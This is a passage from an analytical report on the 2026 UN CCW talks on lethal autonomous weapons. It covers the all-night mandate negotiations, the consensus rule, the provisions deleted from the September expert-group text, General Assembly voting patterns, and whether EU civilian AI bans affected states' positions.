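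| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborating an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

In this account, the supporters made most of the concessions, hoping to win over both Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly still objected at 2:00 to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase about prohibitions. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised any negotiations.

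Løvold is only one observer of sessions that were closed to the public, and he wants a treaty. His reports about Russia's instructions come from corridor conversations, but other coverage supports the outline of his account. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Guardian report that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections and ended just before 5:00 with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The order of the intermediate drafts is less certain than the beginning and the end.

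If the account is right, Russia's stated reason for opposing a treaty does not fully explain its behaviour. A government that thinks existing law is sufficient might have accepted a protocol that mostly codified that law. But the Friday draft also allowed negotiators to develop new rules "where appropriate". Even if the protocol had only codified existing law, states would have had to agree on what that law means, including how much human control it requires, and Russia wanted to decide that for itself.

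The parties adopted a mandate for the expert group to draw up an instrument by consensus. The talks will run until 2028, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* for the technology site TNW. Schialer's proposal had the same end date, but the parties did not commit to having a protocol by then.

### Whether the talks have stalled

The broadcaster CNA changed its headline about this result within about three hours. It first published the article as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), then renamed it *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new headline ended with a mention of the lack of any firm commitment.

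The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced by the law professor Andreas Ziegler in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, and the UN's disarmament chief also presented the outcome as progress. Both had an interest in doing so, since they were responsible for the process and will need governments to keep taking part in it.

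Still, the successive mandates give their reading some support, because each time the parties asked for something closer to a finished text. They asked for a discussion of questions in 2013, possible measures in 2021, elements of an instrument in 2023, and an instrument in 2026. The group also has an agreed description of autonomous weapons to work from, which the United States said had "long eluded" it.

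The verb "elaborate" is less of a defeat than it may seem, because a mandate to "elaborate" can still produce a binding treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted a binding treaty based on the committee's work. That mandate, however, already named a convention as the goal. In Geneva the parties gave up the word "protocol", and with it any promise that the result would be law, which was probably a greater loss than the word "negotiate".

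Critics can also point out that a government that opposes a treaty can agree to every one of these steps without giving up much. It can help draft an instrument for two years and then insist in 2028 that the instrument be a political declaration. In September, Ireland and Brazil had rejected any mandate that merely continued the old discussions. Panama had suggested that the group meet for at most five days if it had no mandate to negotiate. The supporters got more than a renewal of the old mandate, but less than what they had called the minimum.

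The major military powers are hardly closer to accepting binding rules than they were in 2018, when a binding instrument was already one of the options before the group. It is accurate to call the talks "stalled" in that respect, but the drafting moved further between 2023 and 2026 than in the previous decade.

### What the consensus rule explains

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, blamed the CCW's consensus principle for what he called "an empty agreement". Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues more generally that consensus in the CCW gradually turned from an aspiration into a requirement, and that anyone willing to withhold agreement gains disproportionate leverage.

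The consensus rule explains a good deal. With majority voting, the conference would almost certainly have adopted its agenda on Monday, and probably the mandate for a protocol by 2028. The rule also explains why the protocol's supporters kept making concessions. Any of them could also have vetoed the final text, but that might have left the expert group without a mandate. This would have hurt them more than Russia, which was content with existing law and therefore had the advantage under the consensus rule.

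It does not explain why Russia and the United States opposed a binding protocol, or what a vote against their wishes would have achieved. Because states join each CCW protocol separately, a majority could have adopted one by vote and both countries could have stayed outside it. Singapore's delegate made this point in September, saying that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons were not party to it.

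Supporters answer that a treaty can affect states that stay outside it by making a weapon harder to export or more embarrassing to use. Earlier campaigns took this approach when they left the CCW to negotiate treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Some supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty were reluctant to do the same. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but cautioned against moving the discussion elsewhere, arguing that only a shared forum brings together states with different security interests and capabilities. South Korea and Japan also stressed keeping the major powers involved.

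The majority had one other option within the convention, a special conference on a new protocol. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can have one convened, and Panama suggested in September that states explore this. Sixty-five parties would be enough, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 that were ready for negotiations by August. But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore have argued that it still had a veto over the final protocol. Supporters may also have thought that neither Russia nor the United States was likely to accept a protocol begun without them.

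The consensus rule also makes it difficult to tell how many states were opposed, because once Russia refused the word "negotiate", no other government had to. Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, and the Swissinfo article that Ziegler excerpts names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate. The first version of the CNA article also listed Israel, but the later version named only Russia and the United States. Yet Løvold attributes the last objections to Russia alone. Nobody outside the American delegation can be sure whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 text by itself or accepted a negotiation whose legal outcome was open.

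Earlier CCW negotiations are the best guide to how much the consensus rule matters by itself. The parties also worked by consensus when they banned blinding lasers in 1995, and when they mandated experts to negotiate on explosive remnants of war and adopted a protocol in 2003. Bot Mutiny relays the Guardian's statement that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is true only if one leaves out the 2003 protocol, which deals mostly with clearing up munitions after a war. No major military power was determined enough to stop either text. In November 2026 at least one was, and under the consensus rule its refusal decided the outcome for all 128 parties.

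## What was deleted from the September 2026 text

The November conference could build on the expert group's September report, but governments had removed a good deal of its text before adopting it. These deletions are useful evidence of what they objected to. A delegation can call for legal clarity in general terms for years, but to have a sentence deleted it has to identify the sentence and usually give a reason.

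The natural baseline for comparison is the GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025, which the group had agreed on only provisionally. UNODA (2026) also lists a draft final report of 7 July 2026 and a revision of 3 September, one day before the session was due to end. A United Nations transcript records that on the evening of 4 September the chair proposed stopping the clock so that delegates could keep working under that date. They finished early on 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty and published a list of what was cut from the report.

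| Provision | December 2025 | 3 September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a LAWS | Yes | Yes, but still in dispute | Yes |
| Ban on using LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule against making, stockpiling or transferring them | Yes | No | No |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | "Control and human judgement" |
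| Ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design and development | Yes | Yes | No |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | Narrower in places | IHL |
| Measures against bias | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable | No | Yes | No |
| Explainable | No | No, though the July draft had it | No |

### Who removed what

Press coverage focused on the last night. On 26 September the Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours working through the draft and removing one safeguard after another. NV and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) both summarise the article. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, and the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. The cameras were off, and civil-society observers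 had to leave. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

The previous day's public debate supports much of this account but also shows that the two governments wanted different changes. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that afternoon's debate, the United States asked the group to delete the paragraph that required LAWS to be predictable, reliable and traceable. Israel supported the request. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on design and development, and to replace "should" or "must" with "are encouraged to" in two provisions on accountability. It did not comment on the terms "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable".

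The United States and Russia disagreed on one point, a clause saying that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". The United States had objected to it because some rules, such as those on mines, do depend on the technology. Russia wanted the clause restored.

The Dutch chair had made two of the cuts himself by then. He said that morning, according to another United Nations transcript, that he had removed the rule against manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring unlawful LAWS because delegations could not choose between "shall" and "should". Some rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He also removed the word "explainable". Germany, Brazil, Ireland and several others regretted losing the manufacturing rule but were willing to go on without it. Germany said for the record that it still considers the subject an integral part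 of future negotiations.

The group had already held private consultations, without civil society, on two evenings in March (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Austria objected to the timing the following week, when its delegate said that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute to a text that had taken three years (United Nations transcript of that meeting).

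Under the consensus rule, everyone else also had to accept those changes. Norway had warned on the Thursday that the draft was a "razor-thin landing zone" and that further weakening would make it hard to support. Cuba, Panama and Switzerland said much the same. They joined the consensus anyway, presumably because a report with gaps would be more useful to them in November than no report.

### The definition and the human role

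The definition survived the deletions better than the rest of the text. Before the text was adopted, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a drone out of the definition by selling it as a remotely piloted aircraft if it can also find and attack targets by itself.

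The wording on the human role changed more. The December text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure compliance with the law. According to Varella, the United States refused the term "human control" in March and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By September the draft had "control and human judgement", so "human" applied only to "judgement". An observer from Nottingham University wanted "human" restored before "control". Stop Killer Robots thought the text still recognised that people exercise control, and France and Italy said the same of the adopted report. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly".

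The practical measures probably matter more than the order of the words. In December these included limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may make by itself. States were also to ensure that a LAWS could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Türkiye's delegate was still referring to a provision about mission parameters on the evening of 4 September. A few days later, France listed limits on changing them as missing from the report, along with legal reviews of modified systems. Both therefore appear to have been deleted on the last night. The United States had said on the Thursday that it could not accept the paragraph on reviewing modified systems, and Russia had called it redundant.

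The 3 September draft also added the words "as feasible" to a provision on exercising judgement. Sri Lanka's delegate argued that this turned a legal duty into an operational preference, because an army in intense fighting could always call supervision unfeasible.

According to the Post, the two delegations also removed a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. This is the most alarming deletion the newspaper reports, and the hardest to match to a specific provision. If it meant that someone had to approve each target, it would have ruled out LAWS by definition. The nearest provision in the December text is milder, calling for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the system's targeting functions. A commander could do that before launch for a whole class of vehicles. If this was the provision deleted, the loss was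 real but smaller than the Post's description implies.

### Ethics, design and the applicable law

In December the same provision included "due regard for ethical considerations" in a list of things that states "should" do. Even this mild request was deleted, and Panama named its absence among the report's gaps.

The deleted paragraph on design and development would have required states to take the prohibitions and other measures into account when designing and developing LAWS, as well as when using them. Russia called it redundant. Brazil replied that the point appeared nowhere else in the text and that design is the most critical phase, because it determines whether anyone can comply later. Pakistan thought that if the paragraph was redundant, keeping it would do no harm. Russia instead offered a passage from the group's 2019 report under which states must consider the risk of civilian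 casualties during design, development, testing and deployment, and South Korea thought this could replace the disputed paragraph. Unlike the deleted paragraph, the 2019 passage does not require states to take the prohibitions into account during design.

This deletion and the loss of the manufacturing rule are probably the most informative for anyone interested in frontier capability bans. Both provisions limited what a state may build, while the remaining text mostly covers how a state may use what it has built. The EU's AI Act has a similar limit because it exempts research and testing, but its legislators were protecting companies, whereas the governments in Geneva were protecting their own weapons programmes. The rule those governments gave up applied only to weapons that nobody could lawfully use.

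Narrowing the text from international law to IHL affects situations outside war. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that police and security forces may also use autonomous weapons against people. Human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A text limited to IHL does not address this. Neither such a text nor the AI Act would cover an interior ministry that armed a border drone on national security grounds, although human rights law would still bind it. The chair's summary of the adopted report refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly broader than IHL because many states accept that human rights law also applies during wars.

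### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

None of these four words appears in the December text, although parts of it have a similar purpose, such as a request that states ensure those responsible for a system can adequately anticipate its effects. By July the draft had a paragraph with all four, and the ICRC urged governments to keep it. The chair then dropped "explainable", and the other three were deleted on the last night. The group had therefore tried out four terms for a few months and failed to agree on them, rather than abandoning long-settled language.

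Delegations explained their doubts most fully in the United Nations transcript of 2 September. Britain's delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms but have no distinct legal meaning. She thought some colleagues had misunderstood "traceable", which generally means that the data and decision logic behind a system's output can be reconstructed, not that an attack can be traced to the person responsible. She therefore proposed to keep only "explainable". The next day, the chair removed that word but not the other two.

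Türkiye objected to the standard. Its delegate said nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system, or for any complex system, and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably". Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability was impossible and was open to any qualifier. Australia, France, Singapore and Japan had also asked for one. A compromise on this point was close, so it seems less likely that the technical difficulty alone explains the deletion. Israel's objection went further, since its delegate could not see how the terms related to IHL at all.

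Switzerland answered that point by asking how an army can comply with IHL if it cannot predict what its weapon will do. A commander who cannot foresee the harm to civilians cannot weigh it against the military advantage. Utrecht University's delegate made a similar argument but thought the labels were unnecessary. Her delegation thought other paragraphs already covered most of the substance of predictability, reliability and explainability, and that only traceability was not properly covered elsewhere. She proposed adding a one-sentence request that states keep records such as operational logs.

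The chair's summary retains part of what "predictable" and "explainable" meant, since it mentions a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a LAWS in different circumstances. But Human Rights Watch counts traceability among the deletions, and the 3 September draft had already reduced the December wording on investigating and reporting incidents to a general reference to internal mechanisms. If the drone that hunts air-defence vehicles destroyed a farmer's truck, investigators would want to know what its sensors recorded and why the software found a match. An army that keeps no logs would be harder to hold to account, as Pakistan pointed out when it defended traceability.

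### Whether civilian norms met a security text here

Several of these terms also appear in civilian AI policy. The OECD's 2019 AI principles call for explainability and traceability, and the United States, Israel and Türkiye are all OECD members. The G20, which includes Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's in the same year. The September 2026 deletions could therefore be read as governments refusing for weapons the standards they had accepted for AI in general.

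The terms had already moved from civilian into military policy, at least on paper, before anyone proposed them for this text. In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for its own use of AI, including "traceable" and "reliable". Britain and Utrecht University both noted that such terms already appear in national and international statements on responsible military AI. "Predictable" comes at least as much from the weapons debate as from civilian policy, since the ICRC had campaigned against unpredictable autonomous weapons for years. The United States objected when the terms were about to become part of an international instrument.

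This distinction makes sense from a government's point of view. A defence ministry that adopts a principle decides for itself what the principle requires and can change it later. The Pentagon, for instance, is revising its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons without asking any other country. Once the same word is in an agreed international text, other governments can argue about what it means and whether a particular weapon complies. The American delegation's other edits fit this explanation. It accepted "must" where it saw an existing legal obligation and proposed "need to" where it didn't. It was comfortable with most of the measures on testing, training and bias as long as the text tied them to compliance with IHL.

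The United States and Russia do not appear to have objected to civilian vocabulary as such. Bias is as much a civilian concern as explainability, yet on 3 September nobody asked to delete the December text's paragraphs on it. Those paragraphs asked states to mitigate unintended bias, including in data sets, and automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily. The United States even wanted to drop the qualifier "as feasible", which would have made the request slightly stronger. Human Rights Watch does not list bias among the deletions, so these measures probably survived in some form.

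The deletions also bear only indirectly on the precedent argument, which concerns civilian bans. The OECD principles are voluntary standards of good practice and prohibit nothing, while civilian bans are binding and much narrower. The deletions in Geneva show that agreement on civilian principles did not carry over into a security text. A government might find it easier to extend a precise ban than a broad principle, or it might resist the ban more because it would constrain the army.

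Delegates seldom argued from civilian law. On 2 and 3 September they mostly cited the preamble of the CCW, the 2019 guiding principles and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Nottingham University's delegate made the clearest appeal to civilian practice, saying that regulators of AI and robotics know the four disputed terms and that some legally binding instruments contain them. Two days earlier, campaigners and a German political foundation had held a lunchtime event comparing the EU's AI Act with South Korea's AI law and discussing what the two laws implied for the weapons talks. Portugal, which is bound by the Act, told the group that the legal and ethical framework for AI was lacking or unclear in several domains.

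### What the surviving prohibitions add to existing law

The prohibitions lost the manufacturing rule between December and 3 September but otherwise changed little in substance. They ban the use of LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. They also ban attacks on civilians. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances" with a statement that such weapons "must not be used". Norway thought the two meant more or less the same but preferred an explicit prohibition. Russia seems to have got its wording, since Türkiye's delegate listed two of these paragraphs the next day among those that use "must".

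All of these acts were already illegal. The rule on unnecessary suffering is in the preamble of the CCW, and deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime whatever the weapon. A ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL by definition adds no prohibitions to those already in IHL.

One paragraph arguably went a little further by banning the use of LAWS if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. IHL already bans attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. Adding "anticipate" might extend the ban to a learning system that passed its tests but could behave differently in an unfamiliar city. But the December version of the sentence ended with "as required by IHL", which lets a government that thinks IHL demands little foresight continue as before. The paragraph's fate is also uncertain. The United States had technical concerns about it throughout, and a week later the ICRC still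 counted a ban on unpredictable weapons among the unresolved disputes.

The requirement for control and human judgement is more likely to be new, because the treaties on the law of war contain no general requirement of human control over weapons. Governments that want a treaty can now point out that the United States and Russia joined a consensus that control and human judgement are needed.

Türkiye tried to limit such arguments before the adoption. In a statement for the record, its delegate said that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to obligations each state already has. The delegate added that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant human control. Türkiye also did not accept that the text reflects customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties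 they have joined, and said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

Nobody challenged the statement in that sitting, though one government's statement does not determine what a text means for the other 127. Supporters of a treaty agreed that the elements are not binding but disagreed with Türkiye about what should come next. France had told the group that the draft was not a treaty, and Panama said after the adoption that the elements were not binding.

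The ICRC's working paper shows what a text that went beyond existing law would contain. The ICRC called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations but asked for two more rules. One would restrict LAWS to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can be lawful targets only briefly. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and ordinary passengers later, when an autonomous weapon might still treat it as a target. The December text had a version of this rule, limiting use to "military objects", but it was gone by July, well before the final night of the talks.

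The other proposed rule would ban LAWS that target people. It covers any system with a target profile that represents people, and any system that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, wording close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because the people in front of it may be civilians or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that armed groups may acquire or misuse such weapons, and that criminals or terrorists could use them.

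Under IHL, an army may use a drone that attacks anyone who looks like a fighter if the drone can distinguish fighters from civilians well enough and meets the other requirements, and the army's lawyers can argue that it does. The ICRC's rule would ban the drone even if they were right. Russia and the United States did not have to delete this ban in September, because neither the December text nor the July draft contained it.

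## How states voted, and whether those with civilian AI bans voted differently

The deletions in Geneva are good evidence of what Russia and the United States would not accept, but little evidence of where most other governments stood. The CCW keeps no list of which countries supported or opposed a treaty. The UN General Assembly decides by majority and has recorded each country's vote on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

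### The votes in New York

The Assembly votes on each resolution twice, first in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, and again a few weeks later in plenary, where the resolution formally passes. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining. The states named for 2023 are from the committee vote, and those for 2024 and 2025 are from the plenary vote.

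| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine |
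| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* covers the 2023 committee vote, and Human Rights Watch (2024) covers that year's plenary. The names of states for 2024 come from the official roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and those for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The First Committee voted again in October 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

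The resolution received 156 votes in committee in 2025 and 163 in 2026, but a change that small means little. In 2025 alone, it gained eight votes between the committee and the plenary, probably because more delegations were in the room.

The General Assembly did not ask governments to give up a weapon in any of its first three resolutions, so a government could vote for all three and still refuse a treaty. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views. The next resolution created a new UN forum for discussion (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In 2025 the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".

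Some governments that voted yes also had reservations. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists separate votes on eleven paragraphs of that year's resolution. In plenary, 14 states abstained on one of the operative paragraphs, twice as many as abstained on the whole resolution.

### Who changed sides

The United States made the most important change, voting yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025, after the change of administration. It did the same on a separate resolution about AI in the military domain. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation explained its vote on that resolution by saying the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime. This objection to international rule-making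 on military AI in general would apply at least as strongly to a treaty on weapons.

The United States had supported two resolutions without accepting any limit on its arsenal, so it had nothing to undo when it reversed its position. Other governments that voted yes could reverse theirs just as easily.

Israel moved from abstaining to voting no in 2025. Burundi went from yes to no and Argentina from yes to abstaining. North Korea abstained in committee in 2023 and has voted no in plenary since.

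India moved the other way, from voting no in 2023 to abstaining in 2024. In the 2025 plenary it was listed among neither the no votes nor the abstentions, so it either voted yes or did not vote. India still asked for more deliberation in Geneva the following September. Mali and Niger, which had voted no in committee in 2023, voted yes in 2024. The United Arab Emirates also voted yes in 2024, after abstaining in 2023.

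China and Türkiye abstained in all three votes on autonomous weapons, but neither opposed nor abstained on the 2025 resolution about military AI, which provided only for informal exchanges in Geneva. Poland did the same in 2025. These governments seem to have been comfortable discussing military AI but more cautious when a text mentioned future negotiations on a particular kind of weapon.

### Counting supporters in Geneva

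The CCW has no roll calls, so campaigners and diplomats have counted supporters by collecting statements. Their totals differ widely because they counted different things.

| When | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | States that joined Brazil's statement calling the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations |
| End of 2025 | 46 | All states that had taken that position by then |
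| 4 September 2026 | 76 | The same, including 70 parties to the CCW |
| 4 September 2026 | 130 | States that had ever expressed general support for a binding instrument |
| Mid-November 2026 | 98 | States supporting a binding instrument midway through the Review Conference |

The figure of 42 states comes from a joint statement to which those states put their names. All later totals come from Stop Killer Robots or its monitoring project, Automated Decision Research. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains how the total grew from 46 to 76. In March 2026, 26 more countries backed negotiations on the basis of the text, some through a statement by the African parties to the CCW. Four more joined in the last week of the expert group's talks.

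The 76 states had called the text a good enough basis for negotiating "an instrument", but some had never explicitly supported a legally binding one. They endorsed versions that existed between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the deletions on the last night. The 130 states had all supported a binding instrument at some point, though not necessarily this text or this forum, and some are not parties to the CCW.

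The figure of 98 is the closest thing to a count of support for the decision the Review Conference faced. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) likewise reported that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up 77% of its 128 members. The 98 probably include some governments, such as Switzerland, that were only open to a binding protocol.

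Support for a binding instrument was lower among the most active governments. Automated Decision Research identified 26 countries that each spoke at least five times in the expert group's formal meetings in March 2026. Of these, 13 (half) supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Among all UN members, about two-thirds (130 of 193) supported one. States with advanced weapons programmes have more reason to follow the talks closely and more to lose from a treaty, which would explain the gap.

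### EU members and everyone else

If the AI Act's bans had made governments more willing to restrict autonomous weapons, the EU's 27 member states should have become more supportive of such restrictions over time, compared with the rest of the world. The EU had not yet adopted the Act when the First Committee voted in 2023. By the December 2024 vote it had adopted the bans, but they did not yet apply. By December 2025 they had applied for ten months.

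For each vote, the share for other countries is the number of non-EU yes votes divided by the number of non-EU countries that voted or abstained. In 2024, for example, 166 states voted yes, including 22 EU members, and 184 voted or abstained, including all 27 EU members. That leaves 144 yes votes out of 157 outside the EU, or 92%. For the two CCW documents at the bottom of the table, the denominators are the 27 EU members and the other 101 parties.

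| Measure | EU members | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in committee, 2023 | 27 of 27 (100%) | 137 of 150 (91%) |
| Yes in plenary, 2024 | 22 of 27 (81%) | 144 of 157 (92%) |
| Yes in plenary, 2025 | 26 of 27 (96%) | 138 of 150 (92%) |
| Joined the CCW paper backing negotiations, November 2025 | 15 of 27 (56%) | 27 of 101 (27%) |
| Proposed a mandate for a binding protocol, October 2026 | 3 of 27 (11%) | 4 of 101 (4%) |

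The figures for 2023 and 2025 assume that every EU member took part in the vote, because the published lists name only the states that opposed or abstained. A few absences would change the percentages slightly.

EU support fell after the Union adopted its bans, then mostly recovered, while support elsewhere hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the precedent argument, because EU members were already unanimous in 2023 and their support could not rise. The Assembly also voted on a different question each year, which makes the votes harder to compare.

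The joint paper is a better test because joining it required more of a government than voting yes in New York. In CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025), 42 parties said they were ready to move ahead towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text, and two observer states, Kiribati and Thailand, associated themselves with the paper. EU members were about twice as likely as other parties to join. Supporters of the precedent argument can reasonably cite this gap.

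But the gap probably has older causes. Austria, Brazil and Chile jointly proposed treaty negotiations in 2018, and the European Parliament called for negotiations on a ban that September, before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Twelve of the 27 signatories from outside the EU were Latin American, and Norway and Switzerland helped submit the paper although the AI Act did not bind them at the time.

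The 101 other parties also include most of the world's military powers. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye are all in this group, and none of them joined the paper. They have large armed forces, arms industries or serious conflicts with their neighbours, any of which could explain why they did not join. But having an arms industry did not stop France, Germany, Italy and Sweden from signing, and all four make advanced weapons.

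The gap between EU members and other parties had already narrowed by September 2026, when 70 parties backed negotiations. Even if all 27 EU members were among them, at least 43 other parties were too, or 43% of those outside the EU. If the EU total had stayed at 15, the other 55 would have come from outside the EU, and the share backing negotiations would have been almost equal in the two groups. Much of the growth in support came from African governments, which the EU's bans do not bind.

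Comparing only NATO members removes some of the differences between alliances. In 2024, 18 of the 23 NATO members in the EU voted yes (78%), compared with eight of the nine outside it (89%). In 2025 the order reversed, to 22 of 23 (96%) and seven of nine (78%), again assuming that nobody was absent. The American vote accounts for part of the reversal, because one state out of nine is 11 percentage points. These samples are too small to isolate the effect of a domestic AI law.

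### Five abstentions under the same law

All 27 EU members have the same bans, so the bans cannot explain why their votes differed. In 2024 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained, and the other 22 voted yes.

Geography explains much of this split. Eight EU members share a land border with Russia, Belarus or Ukraine: Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. Five of the eight abstained, but none of the other 19 did. The joint paper of 2025 divided the EU along similar lines, with two of the eight joining it and 13 of the 19. (One of the remaining six was the Netherlands, which was chairing the expert group and may have stayed off the paper for that reason.)

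Finland does not fit this explanation well. It has the EU's longest border with Russia, yet it voted yes in 2024 and joined the joint paper. Hungary did both too, although its government was on much better terms with Moscow. Bordering a hostile power or a country at war makes a government more likely to hesitate, but other things evidently matter too.

The five abstainers may also have objected to the forum more than to limits on the weapons. The 2024 resolution opened a second set of talks in New York, where states lack the veto they each have in the CCW. In 2025 the Assembly directed its main request to the CCW, and of the five, only Poland abstained again. If so, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania were defending the CCW's role, and their abstentions are poor evidence of what they think about a ban. Still, a preference for talks in which every state has a veto may itself reflect security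 concerns.

At first glance, those four governments' votes look like the best evidence for the precedent argument. The governments abstained in December 2024, the AI Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, and the governments did not abstain in December 2025.

Their earlier and later votes make this interpretation unlikely. None of the four had opposed or abstained in committee in 2023, before the bans existed, so in 2025 they were returning to their old position. Ukraine, which the AI Act does not bind, also abstained in 2024 but neither abstained nor voted no in 2023 or 2025. Fiji, India and Syria also stopped abstaining in 2025 without voting no. In all, four of the five EU abstainers stopped abstaining, compared with four of the ten others, but the ten included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, which had abstained from the start.

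This explanation fits Poland less well. Poland had the same AI bans as its neighbours but abstained even when the Assembly sent the matter back to the CCW. Whatever persuaded the other four states was not enough to persuade Poland, and the bans clearly did not require it to take a particular view of autonomous weapons.

### Whether anyone cited the civilian bans

Civilian bans could influence governments without visibly affecting votes, for example by giving diplomats an argument. If they did give diplomats an argument, we would expect someone to use it.

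The 42 parties to the joint paper could easily have cited the AI Act as a precedent. Fifteen of them had to enforce it, and the paper explicitly defends a mix of prohibitions and restrictions, which is also how the Act deals with dangerous uses of AI. The paper instead cites the CCW's existing protocols and the expert group's earlier conclusions as precedents. It cites the UN Secretary-General, the president of the ICRC and the Pact for the Future, a declaration that UN members adopted in 2024, on the urgency of the issue.

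Campaigners made a similar choice. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' briefing to governments before the final talks, based its case on the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, reports of civilian harm linked to military AI in Iran and Gaza, and the number of states already in favour. It did not mention the EU's bans or any others. The campaign's website has a section on "digital dehumanisation", about how technology reduces human value, a concern that could apply to a welfare authority's scoring software as well as to a weapon. However, that argument would rest on a shared harm rather than on a law that already forbids it.

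In the records reviewed, no delegation, campaign group or the European Parliament cited a civilian AI ban as a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons. The closest things were the Nottingham University delegate's remark that some binding instruments already use terms such as "traceable", and the lunchtime event on the European and South Korean AI laws.

Supporters of a treaty have sensible reasons not to cite the AI Act. Opponents could reply that the Act excludes military systems. Citing it might also make a global treaty look like a European project, which would do little to win over Russia or the United States. The CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers is a more useful precedent in these talks because it restricts what armies may do.

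## Survey experiments: support for a ban when security is at stake

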